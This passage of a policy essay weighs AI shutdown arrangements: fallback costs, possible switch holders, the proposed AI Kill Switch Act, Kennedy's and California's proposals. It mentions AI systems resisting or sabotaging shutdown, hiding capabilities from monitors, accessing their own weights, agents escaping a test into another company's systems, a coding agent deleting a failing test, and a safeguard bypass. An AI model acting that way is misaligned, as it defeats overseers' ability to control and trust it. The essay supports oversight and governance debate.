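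OpenAI's pause in training is much weaker evidence that a society could switch off AI it depends on. A company that stops training a new model loses time and money, but no hospital has to find another way to treat its patients. The pause also had limits. Le Recul's *OpenAI suspend l'entraînement de ses modèles, puis en sort un nouveau* (2026) reports that the pause had no end date, but that OpenAI put a new model online four days later.

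### What keeps shutdown affordable

A society that prepares in advance can switch off AI with less disruption. The most obvious preparation is to have another way to do the work. In ITPro, Darren Guccione of Keeper Security advises companies to list where they use AI in important processes and which suppliers those processes rely on. Gary Barlet of Illumio, another security company, suggests lining up alternative models so that a company doesn't depend on one provider.

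A second model is a good fallback if one supplier fails, but not if the problem affects AI systems generally, and it can even make a shutdown harder. Barlet's precaution and the understudy in Nguyen's theatre are the same arrangement, since software that switches smoothly to another model keeps a service running and also keeps a runaway agent going. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise note that redundancy can preserve services during a shutdown, but extra copies of a dangerous process make it harder to stop. So the city's last fallback should probably be much simpler, such as a points formula and a printed list of applicants.

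The fallback also needs people who can run it, but fewer than the system replaced. Suppose an officer can decide 8 applications a day by hand, or 160 a month. The city would need 25 officers to handle all 4,000 monthly allocations. If one in ten is urgent, three officers could handle those 400 while everyone else waited. The council would have to decide in advance what counts as urgent and accept that the other families would be worse off during the shutdown.

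Drills show whether any of this works. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that RAND has run four times, in which participants played senior US officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Such an exercise can reveal that nobody knows who is allowed to decide, but not that the printed list is two years out of date. To find that out, the city would have to switch the system off for a day now and then, allocating flats without it, and some families might get a worse decision that day.

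The remaining precaution is to delegate less. Gulf News points out that software with permission to check invoices doesn't also need permission to pay them. Similarly, the housing system could rank applicants without being able to cancel a tenancy. In an August statement, the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, warned that relying on detection after an incident "will not be enough". Joint guidance from five countries' security agencies in May had urged organisations to decide, before deploying an agent, who can stop it, and to start with small, tightly limited trials, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. The Australian Cyber Security Centre, one of the agencies, also suggests considering whether some repetitive tasks need doing at all.

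These measures all cost money. Profile's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности* reports OpenAI's estimate that monitoring its most capable models adds about 20% to the computing power those models use. Monitoring only helps people notice a problem. Retained staff have to be paid every year, and in most years they will seem unnecessary.

In the earlier example, suppose the city spends 3 a year on staff and drills to keep the cost of going back at 25. Without these preparations, going back in year ten would cost 185, so the city would put up with a fault that costs 30. With them, it could go back for 25 and save 5, so that year's spending would be worthwhile only if such a fault had at least a 60% chance of happening. If the fault cost 200, the city would go back either way, and the preparations would save it 160, so a chance of about 2% would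 justify them. A fallback, like the off switch, is mostly insurance against rare and serious failures, so it is easy to cut from a budget.

### Would competitors who skip it win?

A company that pays for fallbacks has higher costs than one that doesn't, and may lose customers before anything goes wrong. Countries could face a similar disadvantage. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted OpenAI's decision in August to slow its training with Meta's decision to rush ahead. If careful organisations shrink and careless ones grow, fallbacks may become rarer even where they are sensible.

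In the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues that resilience can be a competitive advantage. He expects accidents involving AI to become a normal part of economic life, because people are adding unpredictable agents to already complex and closely connected systems. In his view, the winner will then be whoever gains most from AI after losses from accidents are subtracted. He compares this to a marathon, in which a runner with more endurance can overtake one who started faster.

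The strength of the argument depends on how often accidents happen. Suppose a careless firm earns 100 a year from AI, while a careful one spends 5 on fallbacks and earns 95. A serious accident costs the careless firm 80 and the careful one 20. With one accident in ten years, the careful firm earns slightly more overall, 930 compared with 920. With one in twenty years, the careless firm earns more, 1,920 compared with 1,880. The careful firm does better only if accidents happen more than about once every 12 years, and it also has to stay in business until the first one.

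Jackson's scenarios are hypothetical, and he sets aside who in a society bears the costs, but his argument works only if careless firms pay for their own accidents. Knight Capital did pay, and it needed a $400 million rescue within days. A company whose AI system harms other people may pay very little, in which case it won't lose money in the market for having no fallback.

A rule that binds every competitor would remove most of the disadvantage. Europe's trading firms all have to maintain a kill function, so none can undercut the others by doing without one, and they still compete fiercely on speed. A country can fairly easily impose such a rule on hospitals, banks and councils within its borders. It would still have to worry about foreign rivals, but many of the services it most needs to protect, such as ambulances and council housing, face little foreign competition.

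## Who should hold the off switch, and under what rules?

A law that requires every company to keep an off switch must also specify who may use it. Suppose the firm that supplied the imagined city's housing system can stop it within a minute, and nobody else can. Residents who want it stopped have to persuade a company that earns money every day it runs. If a ministry in the capital holds the switch instead, they have to persuade a minister, who could also switch the system off against their wishes. In both cases someone can stop the system, but the residents still live under a power they can't check.

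### Five possible holders

| Holder | Speed | Knowledge of the system | Answers to | How it might misuse the switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | minutes | the best | owners and customers | leaving a harmful but profitable system on |
| Executive agency | hours or days | mostly what developers report | a president or minister | punishing critics or favouring a rival firm |
| Court | days for a temporary order, often years for a judgment | what the parties present | the law and higher courts | little on its own initiative, though firms may sue to hurt competitors |
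| Elected body | weeks to years | usually little | voters | cutting off an unpopular minority |
| International body | probably slow | what member states share | member governments | serving its strongest members |

Developers are the obvious choice in an emergency, because they can see what their systems are doing and need nobody's permission to stop them. *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reports that when the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic called for tighter rules on 30 November 2026, both pointed to their companies' recent voluntary pauses. But voluntary restraint is least reliable when stopping would lose a company customers or when the harm falls on other people. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November to make it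 legally responsible for cyberattacks by its agents. If he wins, developers will have more reason to shut down their own systems when they become dangerous.

The US Commerce Department has already taken two AI models offline, more or less by accident. In June 2026 it placed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The controls applied only to foreign nationals, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone until the department lifted the controls later that month. The department acted quickly, but it used a law designed for exports, and American users lost access even though the order wasn't aimed at them.

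Courts have to hear both sides and give reasons, which makes them harder to misuse, but they can act only when somebody sues. In November four nonprofits sued five companies to freeze development of their most advanced AI (Nagle, 2026, *Nonprofits Sue Five Frontier AI Companies to Freeze Development*). A judge can grant a temporary order within days if the danger is clear, but otherwise the case may take years, as it did for people with Robodebt debts.

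An elected body has the best claim to act for the public, but it can rarely decide within hours. It is better suited to writing the rules in advance and making decisions that can wait, such as whether a city should use AI to allocate housing.

An international body could in principle stop copies of a model in several countries at once. The Korea Times' *California governor signs executive order to develop AI 'kill switch'* (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has called for a global regulator led by the United States. Member states would have to agree to enforce the regulator's orders on their own companies. People outside the United States might also reasonably ask how much say an American-led regulator would give them.

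A proposed ballot initiative in California would instead create an independent commission. The summary in the California Attorney General's *REGULATES CERTAIN LARGE ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE (AI) COMPANIES* (2026) describes seven appointed members with specified expertise. The California Legislative Analyst's Office says they could issue emergency orders against imminent catastrophic harm. Such a commission would probably have more expertise than a court and be harder for a governor to pressure than an ordinary department. But voters couldn't remove its members directly, and people who distrust rule by experts may not consider it much of an improvement.

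### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

The most detailed federal proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), which Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It would require developers to be able to shut their systems down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to do so, acting through the director of CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency.

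The bill covers AI systems whose training used computing power worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices. It applies to a company that runs such a system, or a product that incorporates one, and offers it to others, if the company and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. Purely personal, academic and non-commercial uses are exempt. The Secretary would have to update these definitions within 90 days of enactment and then every year.

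The revenue test exempts small firms, but revenue is a poor measure of danger. A well-funded newcomer that earned nothing one year could release a very capable model the next March and stay exempt until the following January. The Secretary could close that gap when updating the definitions, though the bill also directs the Secretary to consider the burden on small businesses.

A covered company would have to maintain the technical ability to:

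- stop the model from producing output
- end users' access to it
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use that the company or the Secretary identifies as risky
- shut the system down.

The Secretary must also consider requiring graduated measures that match how serious and immediate a risk is. Before shutting a system down, a company might slow it, restrict access or computing power, disable one capability, or suspend the whole system. It might also move work that depends on the system to a backup or an earlier version. These steps would make a shutdown much easier to cope with, but the bill requires the Secretary only to consider them, along with the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure.

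The Secretary can issue an emergency order after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. Any of the following counts, if it happens outside structured testing:

1. sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one
2. unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage
3. concealment by the system of its capabilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
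4. a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Examples of loss of control include changing safety restrictions without permission and gaining unauthorised access to the system's own weights. The Department of Homeland Security could act before anyone is harmed. The definition is also very broad. A coding agent that deletes a failing test to make its program look finished has arguably pursued an unintended goal, so the department could have authority to intervene. The bill limits the response by requiring any order to be proportionate.

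The definition is also too narrow for the imagined city. A housing system that does what its operator intended doesn't cause a covered incident, even if every resident wants it gone. The Act deals with AI that goes wrong by its makers' standards, and gives the public no way to reject the aims they chose.

### An order and its appeal

Before issuing an order, the Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company must then carry out the order, preserve the model's weights and records, tell users, as far as practicable, how the order may affect them, and confirm that it has complied. CISA's director checks the company's account through an audit or inspection, and the Secretary reports to Congress on the incident and the order.

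The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but asking doesn't suspend the order. The Secretary then has five days to decide, and silence counts as a refusal. So a company that received an order on a Monday and objected that Wednesday might wait until the following Monday for an answer, with its system off the whole time. The company also has 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order.

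Keeping the order in force during an appeal makes sense in a real emergency, because suspending it would let a dangerous system run for another week. But a mistaken order harms the company and its users, and the bill sets neither a deadline for the court nor an expiry date for the order. Only the company can appeal. A hospital that relied on the model could complain, but it couldn't petition for review under this procedure.

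Fines run up to $2 million a day for breaking the Act's ordinary rules and $20 million a day for violating its emergency provisions. The maximum emergency fine is nearly 15 times the daily revenue of the smallest covered company, which makes $500 million a year from the technology. A company earning $50 billion a year takes in about $137 million a day, so that fine would be only about 15% of the revenue it might lose by obeying. The Attorney General could also sue, and a court order would probably deter such a company more than the fine.

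### Testing and secrecy

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke out of an internal test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, presents the bill as a response to this breach. But the bill excludes incidents inside "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began in such a test and involved a model OpenAI hadn't released, whereas the bill is about systems that companies offer to others.

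A lawyer for the government could answer that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that another company's servers are not one. A lawyer for OpenAI could reply that the evaluation was still "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define. It is hard to predict which argument would win, and it would be better to settle the question before an emergency.

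Some exclusion is reasonable, because testers try to provoke bad behaviour, and developers might test less if every success counted as an incident. Congress could avoid discouraging tests by excluding only incidents whose effects stay inside the test. It could also make clear that the law covers unreleased models, since a developer often learns what a model can do before any customer uses it.

The bill also exempts non-public information that companies submit under it from federal, state and local freedom-of-information laws. Some secrecy is sensible, because an incident report may describe a weakness that nobody has fixed yet. But the exemption has no end date and doesn't distinguish between a security flaw and an embarrassing fact. The duty to report to Congress applies only when the Secretary issues an order, so if the Secretary decided against a shutdown after a serious incident, the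 company and the department might be the only ones who knew there had been a decision to make.

The department may also be slow to learn of an incident. Companies would have up to 15 days to report one, which is a long time to wait before considering an emergency order.

### Senator Kennedy's emergency button

John Kennedy, a Republican senator from Louisiana, proposed letting AI developers decide when to use a kill switch. His AI Emergency Button Act would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to build one in. On 16 September 2026, he asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, blocked it.

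Paul worried that an open-ended requirement would cover ordinary products, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. He proposed that a bipartisan committee study the risks first, which Kennedy rejected as another delay. The bill's failure probably surprised few people, since senators were already saying the day before Kennedy planned to introduce it that none of the AI bills in Congress would move, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*.

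Kennedy's approach avoids giving the government a new power that it could abuse, but it does the least to address the developer's own incentives. If a company had a working switch and refused to use it, the public would know that the system could have been stopped but would be little better protected than before his bill.

### California's change of mind

California had considered a similar duty two years earlier. SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, would have barred developers from training certain powerful models until they could "promptly enact a full shutdown." Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Critics had objected to the shutdown requirement, new liability for harm and the required checks on cloud companies' customers, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). In 2025 Newsom signed a lighter law, SB 53, which requires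 large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents.

On 18 September 2026, two days after the Senate blocked Kennedy's bill, Newsom ordered state agencies to study a kill switch after all. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) links the change to public alarm over AI agents that had escaped their tests and attacked other organisations. The order gave officials and outside experts until 16 November to recommend changes to the law. It did not require a kill switch, as CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* reports.

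Their report goes further than Kennedy's bill and puts more limits on the government than Lieu's. California could order a shutdown if there was compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could ask a court for a temporary injunction. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger passed, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The state's Office of Emergency Services would then investigate what had happened.

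The developer would have the first chance to contain the problem, and the state would step in only if the developer couldn't or wouldn't act. A complete shutdown would be a last resort, according to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*. Companies would work with their cloud providers on plans to stop training, disable agents and restrict access, and independent experts would regularly test those plans.

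The California panel also wants to cut the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, which would give the state a much better chance to act before the harm is over. It suggests that the state assign auditors to companies instead of letting companies hire their own. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a state Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories. That pressure would also indirectly affect any agency that relied on those auditors for its evidence.

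### Where the proposals stand

At the end of November, none of these shutdown powers was law. H.R. 9917 was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected as their caucus chair, wants Congress to pass it in the lame-duck session, between the November election and the start of the new Congress on 3 January 2027. If it doesn't pass by then, somebody will have to introduce it again.

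The new Congress should be friendlier to such a bill, though perhaps not by enough to override a veto. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). President Trump said before the election that he would become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, so even if every Democrat voted for the bill, it would need about 31 more votes in the House and 11 in the Senate.

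California may move sooner. Saxena reports in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* that Newsom announced in late November that his administration had drafted legislation. He wants it passed within 30 days by lawmakers, who return to Sacramento on 7 December. Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to put "real shutdown authority into law", so the plan should outlast Newsom's term even if the legislature misses the deadline.

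A federal law could still weaken it. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, another bipartisan House bill, would stop states from imposing new requirements on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The bill wouldn't necessarily affect a state's power to order a shutdown, but it could deprive the state of the information it needs to use that power. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, is now working on a version that would keep stricter state laws.

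### The case against a government switch

Trump's main objection to AI regulation is competition. In September he dismissed fears about AI as a hoax and urged American companies to stay ahead of China. On this view, a country that can order its best models offline gives its rival an opening. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which supports Lieu's bill, replies that "brakes are the reason cars go fast", and expects companies with reliable controls to win customers in riskier markets. He may be right about hospitals and banks. But a switch controlled by Washington might put off foreign customers, especially after June, when everyone lost access to Anthropic's two models. Still, a switch does little to hold companies back until somebody uses it, so it is a much smaller burden than a general slowdown.

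A second objection is that attackers could use the switch. Someone who stole the right passwords, or forged a convincing order, could cut off thousands of businesses at once. An attacker might also trick a model into causing a covered incident so that the government orders a shutdown. Lieu's bill reduces the danger of forgery by having the department send an order that the company's own staff carry out, so a hacker could not shut a model down directly from a government system. Attackers can already try to exploit large developers' ability to withdraw their models. Routine precautions would help, such as requiring two people to confirm an order through separate channels.

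Abuse by the government itself is harder to guard against. Under H.R. 9917, an emergency order can suspend particular accounts or users. After a real incident, an administration could name a newspaper or a campaign group among the risky accounts and leave the model running for everyone else. It could also shut down one company's system and only slow down a rival's after a similar incident. The proportionality requirement and the court's review would count against both actions, but the court might rule long after an election or a product launch. The officials the Secretary must consult all serve the same president, so they aren't much of a check.

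Supporters reply, with good reason, that the government already has a switch of sorts. Lieu's office says the Commerce Department had to use an export law "awkwardly" in June. Heath (2026) argues in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* that Trump's executive order on AI relies on broad discretion and seeks to bypass ordinary rulemaking and accountability. If officials will improvise a shutdown anyway, a law that names the grounds, requires a report to Congress and provides an appeal is safer than one written for another purpose. But that argument works only if the new law replaces the improvised powers, and H.R. 9917 would not stop a president from using export controls again.

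A shutdown could still harm people who rely on the system. The thresholds in Lieu's bill would exempt most makers of prescription software from building a switch, which partly answers Paul. But if their software ran on a large developer's model, it would stop when the model did. Graduated steps and tested backups would help, and so would letting affected users tell a court what the shutdown was doing to them.

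Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates thinks the discussion is premature. He told NBC News that AI systems can't yet seize computers and resist shutdown, and that he would prefer mandatory monitoring. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, another of the bill's supporters, replies that no law guarantees that developers can stop their most powerful systems when something goes wrong. Both have a point. Monitoring has to come first, but Knight Capital's staff could see that something was wrong and still had no clear procedure for stopping it.

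### What would make the power answerable

Lieu's office cites AI Policy Institute polling in which 86% of voters supported requiring a guaranteed ability to shut AI systems down. That is strong support for an off switch, but it doesn't show whom voters would trust to hold it.

It would help if emergency orders lapsed after, say, 14 days unless a judge extended them. A department with good evidence would lose very little, because it would have two weeks to present it. A department that had acted against a critic would have to justify itself to a judge by a fixed date, instead of waiting for the company to sue. California's requirement to lift an order when the danger has passed is also useful, but officials who misuse the power may also overstate how long the danger lasts.

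The public would need to know when a department orders a shutdown and when it decides against one. The department could publish each order and its reasons within a few days, holding back technical details until engineers had repaired the flaw. It could also publish the number of serious incidents after which it chose not to act. Without that number, voters could not judge whether it shut systems down too rarely.

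Ordinary people would also need some way to start the process. The council in the imagined city might let any two officers stop the housing system for three days, require a public council vote to keep it off for longer, and hold such a vote whenever 5% of residents asked for one. Applicants who had lost out might sign every petition, but they would still have to persuade a majority of the council. Residents could ask for a vote just because they wanted people to allocate the flats, whereas the grounds in Lieu's bill involve a malfunction.

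The same rules would have to cover switching the system back on. After its pauses in 2026, OpenAI decided for itself when its safeguards were good enough to resume. If the housing system's supplier could do the same, it could reverse the council's vote.
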